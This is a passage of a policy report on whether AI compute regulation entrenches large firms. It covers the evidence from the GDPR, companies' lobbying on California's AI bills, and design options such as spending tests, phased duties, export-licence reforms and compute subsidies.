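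The estimate of how many apps left Google's Play Store is doubtful. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) noted that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time, and that Apple's store had no similar drop. More than 100,000 apps vanished from the Play Store in a single day, over a month before the GDPR took effect. Janßen and colleagues also found that apps from six countries outside Europe disappeared at about the same rate as European ones. They attributed this to the law's worldwide reach, but a clean-up by Google would produce the same pattern.

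Some evidence supports Janßen and colleagues. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to a phone's location, were almost twice as likely to disappear within a quarter as apps that didn't. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. However, Google was also penalising apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy.

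The fall in new apps is more convincing because it also happened in Apple's store. By late 2018, new apps per quarter had dropped by about half in both stores. The study's data end five quarters after enforcement began, so they can't show whether entry later recovered. The study also didn't measure whether large developers gained market share. It found that newer apps had more users on average, as one would expect if only the more promising projects were still worth launching.

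### Did firms use less cloud computing?

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) has a better comparison group because it compares European companies with similar American ones that used the same global cloud provider. The European companies reduced their data storage by 26% and their data processing by 15% relative to the American ones. A 2024 version of the paper equates the effect with a 20% rise in the cost of data.

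The records are monthly and run from 2015 to 2021, according to *Firm Responses to the EU's Data Privacy Requirements*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The estimates therefore cover more than three years of the law, far longer than the study of websites. But they come from a single provider, so a company that moved its data to its own servers or another cloud could appear to have cut back.

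A rule can reduce cloud companies' sales even if it applies only to their customers. A 15% fall in processing would cost a provider with $10 million in revenue from the affected customers up to $1.5 million a year, much more than the US government's estimate for running customer checks. Compute rules would probably reduce demand less, because they apply to far fewer customers and don't make ordinary data storage more expensive. The main figures don't show whether small or large providers lost more.

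### How far does the comparison go?

The GDPR covers firms of nearly every size, from Google to a bakery that keeps a list of its customers' email addresses. Most of the duties in the American AI laws apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue. If the GDPR had applied only to companies of that size, the small advertising firms would have had no compliance costs of their own, and the new rules would not have applied to most of the missing apps.

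The effect on app developers is therefore a better guide to the EU's lower tier, at 10²³ FLOP, than to the frontier. Small models are cheap to train, so many companies can try, and it is hard to know which will succeed. The paperwork might end some of those attempts. At the frontier, only a few companies compete, and compliance costs little compared with a training run.

The effect on website suppliers came from customers, so a similar effect could reach even AI developers that the law exempts. Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI system, and its lawyers have read that OpenAI must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor. They may ask a small developer for the same documents, because its legal exemption doesn't limit what customers can ask for. The developer would then have to pay for an audit or lose the sale. No one seems to have measured whether this happens with AI.

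The GDPR also made it harder for companies to share data, which helps a company that already has plenty of its own. Korinek and Vipra note that this can increase the power of dominant firms and give them a reason to buy their suppliers. Training-compute thresholds have no similar effect on data. Export licences have an effect closer to the GDPR's, because a company that already owns chips in a restricted country doesn't have to wait for permission to start using them.

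### What the companies lobbied for

If compute rules protected the leading developers, those companies would probably support them, but their support has been mixed. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that a government agency should license the most powerful models. A year later, OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required much less than licensing.

California's SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors every year. SB 53, which became law in 2025, dropped the audit and shutdown requirements.

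| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said its benefits likely outweighed its costs | Endorsed it before it passed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Wanted California to accept compliance with federal or EU schemes; welcomed the final law |
| Meta | Opposed | Called the final law a positive step |

Google also opposed SB 1047. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was then a newcomer with a very large budget, said California should probably pass it. Start-up investors, including Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, campaigned against it. They argued that it would discourage the release of open models that small companies build on. This is a more plausible way for the bill to hurt start-ups than its direct duties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which exempted small developers but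 could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models.

The simplest explanation for these positions is that companies oppose expensive rules and accept cheap ones. OpenAI and Meta became friendlier as the duties became lighter, even though the rules covered much the same companies. If they had mainly wanted to burden smaller rivals, they would have had reason to ask for a lower threshold or the removal of the revenue test.

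Political spending was also split over regulation. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million that opposes strict AI regulation by the states. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports more regulation. Chilson's argument implies that the established companies would be on the same side.

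### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates found it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, companies that evaluate models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

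The provisions of Anthropic's bill that drew criticism would mostly make regulation lighter, for small developers as well as for Anthropic, although a company writing a bill about itself is a good reason for suspicion. The bill would let a newcomer release its model unless the government won in court, whereas *Certified Safe* would make it wait for a regulator's approval. Unlicensed evaluators should also be cheaper and easier to find, because more firms could offer the service.

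The leaked bill therefore fits a different kind of capture, in which an industry gets the weak rules it wants. The public might face greater risk as a result, but small competitors wouldn't be worse off. Overriding state laws could even help them more than it helps Anthropic, which can afford lawyers in every state. In 2025, Chilson, who worries about large companies shaping the rules, also recommended that Congress override state laws.

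### Six companies and their auditors

In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest cloud companies, aren't among the six.

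The accord puts no duty on anyone else, so it doesn't directly raise small developers' costs. It could still affect them if its standards spread, for example if a government department required suppliers to meet them or an insurer charged more to companies that didn't. If the standards assume a separate safety team and a full-time security staff, a company with 30 employees would find them much harder to meet than Google would.

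The six companies could also hire most of the qualified auditors before Illinois starts requiring audits in 2028. A company that passes $500 million in revenue that year might have to wait or pay more. The shortage should be temporary, because well-paid work from the six companies would encourage more firms to start auditing.

Chilson criticised the Biden administration for a similar approach, arguing that it tried to gather the biggest companies into a "soft standard-setting cabal" that would have disadvantaged smaller ones. The same objection applies to Trump's accord, at least until it is clear who writes the standards and who else has to follow them. The six companies' agreement to be audited is not evidence of harm to competitors, but it would be worrying if they also decided what every future audit must contain.

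### Does support for a rule show capture?

A company can support a rule for reasons other than keeping competitors out. Its managers may believe that AI is dangerous. They may want their largest rivals to take the same precautions, so that caution doesn't put them at a disadvantage. They may prefer one moderate law to fifty different ones, or expect a stricter law if they oppose this one. A developer that already publishes a safety framework can also support a law requiring one because complying will cost it very little.

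Some of these motives are selfish, and some could hurt competitors. Suppose a rule costs Anthropic $1 million because it already has the staff, but costs another large developer $8 million. Anthropic's $7 million advantage isn't much of a barrier between companies with billions in revenue, and the other developer may be a richer company that had spent less on safety. The rule's supporters intended to make such companies catch up.

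A firm's opposition to a rule is also weak evidence of whom the rule would favour. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz both opposed SB 1047, but each had money at stake, so their opposition doesn't show whether the bill would have helped or hurt start-ups.

The text of a rule and how it changed would be better evidence. It would be reasonable to conclude that capture had occurred if a company had secured a requirement that did little for safety and that only it could easily meet, such as a minimum number of security staff. New York's amendments instead made the law lighter, including for well-funded companies with few sales.

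### When entrenchment is likely

Large firms are most likely to gain when small ones need permission before they can sell, because waiting uses up money that a small firm can't easily replace. They are also likely to gain when a rule has high fixed costs and no exemption for small firms, or when customers treat a big supplier as the legally safe choice. Lobbying adds to the danger if leading firms help write detailed standards that smaller companies must later meet.

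| Rule | Small firms with duties | How large firms could gain |
|---|---|---|
| State laws, 10²⁶ operations | Very few | Customers ask exempt firms for the same documents |
| EU systemic-risk tier, 10²⁵ FLOP | A few well-funded developers | They already have safety staff |
| EU lower tier, 10²³ FLOP | Some start-ups | Paperwork is a tiny part of their budgets |
| Customer checks, as proposed in 2024 | Every US provider and reseller | They spread fixed costs over more customers |
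| Chip licences in five countries | Non-American buyers of any size | American companies get chips sooner |
| Approval before release, as proposed | Few at first | The regulator already knows them |

The state laws are the least likely to entrench large firms, although they attract most of the accusations of regulatory capture. The customer checks and chip licences carry a higher risk because they cover many small companies that don't train large models. The licences favour American companies of any size, and they can delay a purchase as well as add paperwork.

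A rule with a fixed threshold can also become more protective of large firms over time, even if nobody changes it. As computing gets cheaper, companies with smaller budgets will cross the threshold, but the established developers will already have paid to set up their compliance systems. The established developers would have little reason to ask for a higher threshold, and the new companies might be too small to persuade a legislature on their own.

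## Which designs reduce the side-effects, and what do they give up?

Better design can spare small companies much of the cost of compute governance, but the rules then usually cover fewer developers or become harder to predict. Phasing in a duty as compute rises above a threshold almost removes the incentive to keep training compute just below it, but also weakens the duty for nearly every model now above the EU's threshold. Subsidising computing power is less dependable, because suppliers can keep much of the benefit.

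### Adding a money test

A law can combine a FLOP threshold with a test of revenue or spending. The state laws now in force use revenue, while California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that legislators added this minimum after critics warned that falling computing prices would bring many ordinary models over the FLOP threshold.

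A spending test adjusts automatically as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves every two years, the training run that $100 million buys will grow from 4.8 × 10²⁵ to 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in four years. But the test misses anyone who finds a cheap way to train a dangerous model. It can also cause disputes about what computing costs on chips the developer already owns.

A revenue test misses a company that has raised billions but has nothing to sell yet. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that tests of a developer's size can overlook small but influential developers, though it also advises against relying on compute alone. A law that covered any developer above either the revenue or the compute threshold would close these gaps, but it would again cover some of the small companies that the revenue test is meant to protect.

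### Letting the threshold move

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers companies with smaller budgets each year. A legislator who wants to prevent this has to choose what the threshold should be tied to. The table shows where a threshold that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP would be after two years if the price of computing halves in that time and the largest training runs grow fourfold each year.

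| The threshold follows | Level after two years | Cost of a run at the line |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10²⁵ FLOP | $10 million |
| The price of computing | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $21 million |
| The largest training runs | 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $166 million |

A compute threshold that rises with the largest training runs exempts the most companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours a rising threshold for this reason and expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what frontier developers spend. The AI Act may require one because, as Heim and Koessler point out, it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The drawback is that a rising threshold can exempt models that are no safer than when they would have been covered.

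The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that the European Commission can amend the EU threshold itself, while California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. The Center wants Congress to have a federal standards body write and update a definition based on capabilities. An American agency would need a clear mandate to do that. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and that they expect explicit authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic importance.

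A definition can also come to cover different systems without anyone updating it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a system as frontier AI if its general capabilities are no more than a year behind the best. It concedes that a change in the pace of progress could sharply alter how many systems that covers. A developer planning a training run a year ahead would have to guess what its competitors will release. A published schedule of future thresholds would be easier to plan around, but it couldn't account for surprises.

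### Phasing in the duty

Some proposals already use more than one threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares plans for international AI agreements, describes two that would require licensing or monitoring above 10²⁵ FLOP and prohibit training above 10²⁷. Tiers like these can also soften the sudden jump in regulatory burden that a single threshold creates.

In the earlier example, the developer's profit is a·ln(C) − 2C million dollars, with C in units of 10²⁴ FLOP. A single $1 million duty at 10 units leads developers that would have preferred runs of 10 to 13.3 units to stop at 10. If the duty instead rose in a straight line from zero at 10 units to $1 million at 100, it would be (C − 10)/90 million dollars between those points. Each extra unit would then incur about $11,000 in duty on top of its $2 million computing price. The developer's best choice would shrink by 0.55%, from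 a/2 to a/2.011, and only developers that wanted between 10 and 10.06 units would stop at 10.

A regulator can't easily divide duties that finely, so a more realistic version has four steps of $250,000, at 1, 2, 4 and 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table assumes that developers' preferred runs are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The average loss is the profit, before subtracting the duty, that developers give up by training smaller models.

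| Design | Preferred runs that stop at a line (× 10²⁵ FLOP) | Developers that stop | Average loss | Average duty if nobody cuts back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single $1 million duty | 1.0–1.33 | 12% | $40,000 | $1 million |
| Four steps of $250,000 | 1.0–1.16, 2.0–2.23, 4.0–4.32, 8.0–8.45 | 17% | $14,000 | $550,000 |
| Straight-line rise | 1.0–1.006 | 0.2% | $1,000 | $320,000 |

Dividing the duty into steps creates more thresholds, so more developers cut their training runs to stay at one. But each gives up much less, so the total loss falls by about two-thirds. A developer that wanted to use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP cuts back to 10²⁵ under the single duty. Under the stepped duty, it trains the model it wanted and pays $250,000. If the duty instead rises in a straight line, it cuts its run by half a percent and pays about $21,000.

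The last column shows what the regulator gives up. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, 31 are between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, so a phase-in over that range would lighten the duties for almost all of them. A developer can start with notification and add documentation, testing and an audit at later steps, but some individual duties, such as incident reporting, are hard to divide. The best candidates for later steps are probably expensive duties that matter most for the largest models, such as independent audits.

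### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. In their sample wording, a law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much this year. They think that five to ten American firms are at the frontier and that this group changes more slowly than the models do, so legislators would rarely need to update the spending threshold.

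This would remove several costly disputes that arise under a training-compute threshold. Companies wouldn't need to argue about whether failed runs count towards the total, or whether a modified model is a new one. They could report regularly on everything they are training or using. The duties could also cover dangers that no single model creates, such as a careless developer letting someone steal a valuable algorithm. The duties would still apply if progress came from something other than larger training runs, a possibility that Caputo (2025) identifies as the main threat to laws based on training compute.

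This design still has a notch, but it affects a narrow range of spending. By the same formula as before, a $3 million duty that starts at $1 billion of spending would give only companies that planned to spend between $1 billion and $1.08 billion a reason to stay below the threshold. A company could try to avoid the duty by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that evasion would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier.

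The larger loss is in coverage, because a developer that spends $200 million a year and trains efficiently would have no duties, however capable its model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based rules won't be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and write that "we do not have any very good answer" for those models. They consider a mixed design, in which training one very large model brings the whole company under the law, a sensible intermediate step.

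### Easier licences for small or trusted buyers

Export licences need different remedies because their main side-effect is delay. An exemption for small orders would help universities and start-ups most. For example, if BIS let each buyer in the five countries that need licences import 64 H100s a year without a licence, a typical academic group would avoid $31,400 of legal work and a wait of perhaps three months.

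Smugglers could also use the exemption by ordering through many shell companies. Moving a million H100s would take about 15,600 shell companies with a limit of 64 chips each, but only about 590 with the limit of roughly 1,700 in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. A low limit is therefore much harder to exploit, but it doesn't help a neocloud that needs 5,000 chips.

Larger buyers could instead get approval in advance as validated end users, a status that the Bureau of Industry and Security created for data centres in 2024. Meeting its conditions is a fixed cost. If security and inspections cost $2 million a year, that would be over 4% of revenue for an operator renting out 1,700 H100s at $3 an hour, but 0.15% for one with 50,000.

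The November 2026 rule effectively pre-approves companies with American headquarters if their suppliers file reports. Basing the exclusion on security standards that any company could meet would be fairer to a Malaysian neocloud. But BIS would then have to check those standards abroad, and it has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff (Tom's Hardware, *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth*).

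### Deadlines for licence decisions

Export licences now take longer to obtain. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) cites official figures showing that the average wait rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* cites chip-industry data showing an average of 76 days for chip exports to allies in the first half of 2025. For a company waiting for 1,000 H100s, each day costs $72,000 in rent, so a 38-day wait costs $2.7 million and a 76-day wait costs $5.5 million.

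Some exporters report much longer waits. In a 2026 survey by the think tank CSIS, 58% of respondents had average waits of more than 180 days, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* acknowledges that the survey mostly reached companies exporting chip-related products. Exporters with bad experiences may also have been more likely to answer.

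The BIS Licensing Efficiency Act, introduced in April 2026, would require the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to decide on license applications within 90 days. Deadlines already exist, though. The agencies that BIS consults have 30 days to respond, and Congress said in 2018 that the whole process should generally take 30 days. The effect of a new deadline depends on what happens when BIS misses it. According to the summary in Congress.wiki's *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026), BIS would have to send the applicant an explanation after 120 days.

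Automatic approval would give applicants more certainty, but an overloaded office would then let dangerous shipments through. Automatic refusal would protect security but leave honest buyers no better off. Hiring more officers avoids this choice. Fifty at $200,000 each would cost $10 million a year, less than the $13 million in rent lost when one order of 1,000 H100s is delayed by 180 days.

### Sharing the compliance work

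Small cloud providers could buy customer checks from a shared service. In 2024, one small provider feared that setting up checks would cost $1 million. If 50 providers split that cost, each would pay $20,000, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $10 million in sales. They would still have to pay for each check, but checking only the largest customers would avoid most of that expense.

A shared service for customer checks would hold the personal details of many providers' customers, so one break-in could expose them all. If a hyperscaler ran it, small providers would be giving their customer lists to a competitor. Lawmakers would also have to decide who is liable for mistakes. A provider that remains fully liable will probably repeat the checks itself and lose the saving, while one with no liability has little reason to report a suspicious customer.

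Frontier developers could share the work through a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules under a government agency's supervision. An article in Lawfare says the US executive branch is considering one for AI. Its rules would bind all frontier developers, who could appeal first to the agency and then to a federal court. The article argues that careful design of the body's governance can prevent the two problems critics usually raise, which are that the industry would capture it and that its rules would stifle development. The effect on new entrants would depend heavily on whether the largest members could outvote the others.

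### Who gains from a compute subsidy?

Governments can also leave the rules alone and make computing cheaper for small companies. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) uses game theory to study who would benefit. The analysis has one provider, which owns a large AI model, and two competing firms that adapt the model and sell the results to consumers. OpenAI and two companies that build legal assistants on its models would be an example.

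The game has three rounds of decisions:

1. The provider sets a fee for fine-tuning, charged per unit of data, and a fee for each query.
2. Each firm decides how much data, V, to prepare and use for fine-tuning.
3. The firms see each other's quality and set their prices, p.

The quality of a firm's product, q, is the quality of the original model plus V. Fine-tuning costs the provider c_F·V² in computing, and preparing the data costs the firm c_V·V². The costs rise with the square of V because large jobs use chips less efficiently and cleaning a large data set involves many more comparisons. Demand for the first firm's product is

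d₁ = 1 − p₁ − θp(p₁ − p₂) + q₁ + θq(q₁ − q₂)

where θp and θq measure how readily customers switch to a cheaper or better product. Qian and colleagues solve the game backwards, starting with the prices, so that each player anticipates how the others will respond.

In the model, the government pays a share of the provider's fine-tuning costs. The provider then lowers its fine-tuning fee, the two firms use more data, and consumers get better products. The provider always earns more, but the firms earn less if computing is expensive enough. In that case they use little data, so the lower fee saves them little, while each has to spend more on data to keep up with the other and the provider may raise its fee for queries.

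Qian and colleagues give general conditions without numbers, so the table shows an example calculated from their equations. It uses a 30% subsidy, the maximum rate they report for Beijing, with θp = θq = 1, c_V = 0.6 and the original model's quality set to zero.

| Effect of a 30% subsidy | Cheap computing (c_F = 0.3) | Expensive computing (c_F = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning fee | Down 28% | Down 7% |
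| Data each firm uses | Up 11% | Up 34% |
| Provider's profit | Up 5% | Up 5% |
| Each firm's profit | Up 6% | Down 3% |
| Consumers' gain per $1 of subsidy | $1.05 | $0.60 |

When computing is cheap, the subsidy benefits everyone, and consumers gain about as much as it costs. When computing is expensive, the provider gains just as much but the firms lose. Even when computing is cheap, the benefit per dollar eventually falls as the subsidy rate rises, and a large enough subsidy costs more than consumers gain.

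Competition policy has different effects in the model. Making it easier to compare prices lowers them, but it also gives firms less reason to spend on quality. Consumers gain from this only when computing or data preparation is expensive. Making it easier to compare quality always helps consumers and the provider, and always reduces the two firms' profits. (Part of the paper's policy discussion swaps the high-cost and low-cost cases; its abstract and formal results agree with the version here.)

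The assumption of a single provider matters most. A firm that could move to a rival provider or an open model could more easily refuse higher query fees. Making it easier to switch might therefore help small developers more than a subsidy would. In *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector?*, Meyers and Bourreau (2025) support the EU's ban on charging customers to move their data out of a cloud, but they want regulators to be cautious about going further while competition is strong.

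Even with many providers, the owners of scarce chips can capture a subsidy meant for customers. If the supply of chips is fixed and the government gives every customer the same percentage discount, customers bid up the rental price until the discount is gone. If the elasticities of supply and demand are both 1, customers keep roughly half of a small subsidy. A grant for a small group, such as university researchers, works better because the group is too small to move the market price. When supply is fixed, the grant still takes chips from other customers, but a new public cluster can add to the supply if its chips would not otherwise have been in use.

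### Triggers based on capabilities or uses

A law could apply to models that show dangerous abilities in tests, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. This is closer to what legislators care about, and it would cover a small, efficient model that a FLOP threshold misses. But a small firm would have to test its model to find out whether the law applied, whereas it can work out its training compute from an invoice. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers would have a reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law.

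A law can also regulate particular uses, such as hiring or lending. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025 that would have required risk plans and impact assessments from AI developers, distributors and many business users. It defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media. The bill had an exception for small businesses, but a company just over the size limit could have faced the paperwork for every covered use.

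Suppose a start-up trains a model with 2 × 10²³ FLOP and sells it for five uses that a law might cover. With invented but plausible prices, its costs would be:

| Trigger | What the start-up must do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁵ FLOP | Check its computing bill | Almost nothing |
| Dangerous capabilities | Test each new model | $50,000 per model |
| Particular uses | Assess five uses at $10,000 each | $50,000, plus updates |

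Use-based rules can also cost the economy more in total, because many more companies use AI than train large models. If 60 frontier developers each spent $3 million a year on compliance, the total would be $180 million. A use-based law that cost each company $10,000 a year would exceed that total if it covered more than 18,000 companies. Such a law might still be worth having for harms such as discrimination in hiring, which don't depend on the model's size.

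*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats compute, capability and risk thresholds as complements with different roles. A small firm would pay least under the combination that Heim and Koessler favour, which uses a compute threshold to select models for further testing. However, nobody would have to test an efficient model that falls below that threshold.

### When are the side-effects worth accepting?

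People who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe may prefer a blunt rule even if it harms some innocent developers, because they consider covering too many models a smaller mistake than missing the one that causes the catastrophe. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for using compute thresholds to trigger a pause in development, because tests of dangerous capabilities can't detect failures that nobody has thought of. It would use such tests to adjust the threshold and let regulators revise it quickly.

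A rule that costs the economy $1 billion a year pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small, so people can disagree widely about whether the rule is worth its cost. Someone who thinks it lowers the chance by 0.1 points will put its benefit at ten times its cost, while someone who thinks it has no effect will consider the $1 billion wasted.

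Even a large risk doesn't justify every strict rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a future in which many people can get dangerous models. They think strict limits on possessing and using such models could conceivably be necessary then, but would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation. They see a stronger case for spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure.

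A large risk also doesn't justify burdens that don't improve safety. If an officer needs two days to examine a licence application but the applicant waits 90, the other 88 days don't make anyone safer. Governments have equal reason to eliminate that delay whether or not they fear catastrophe.
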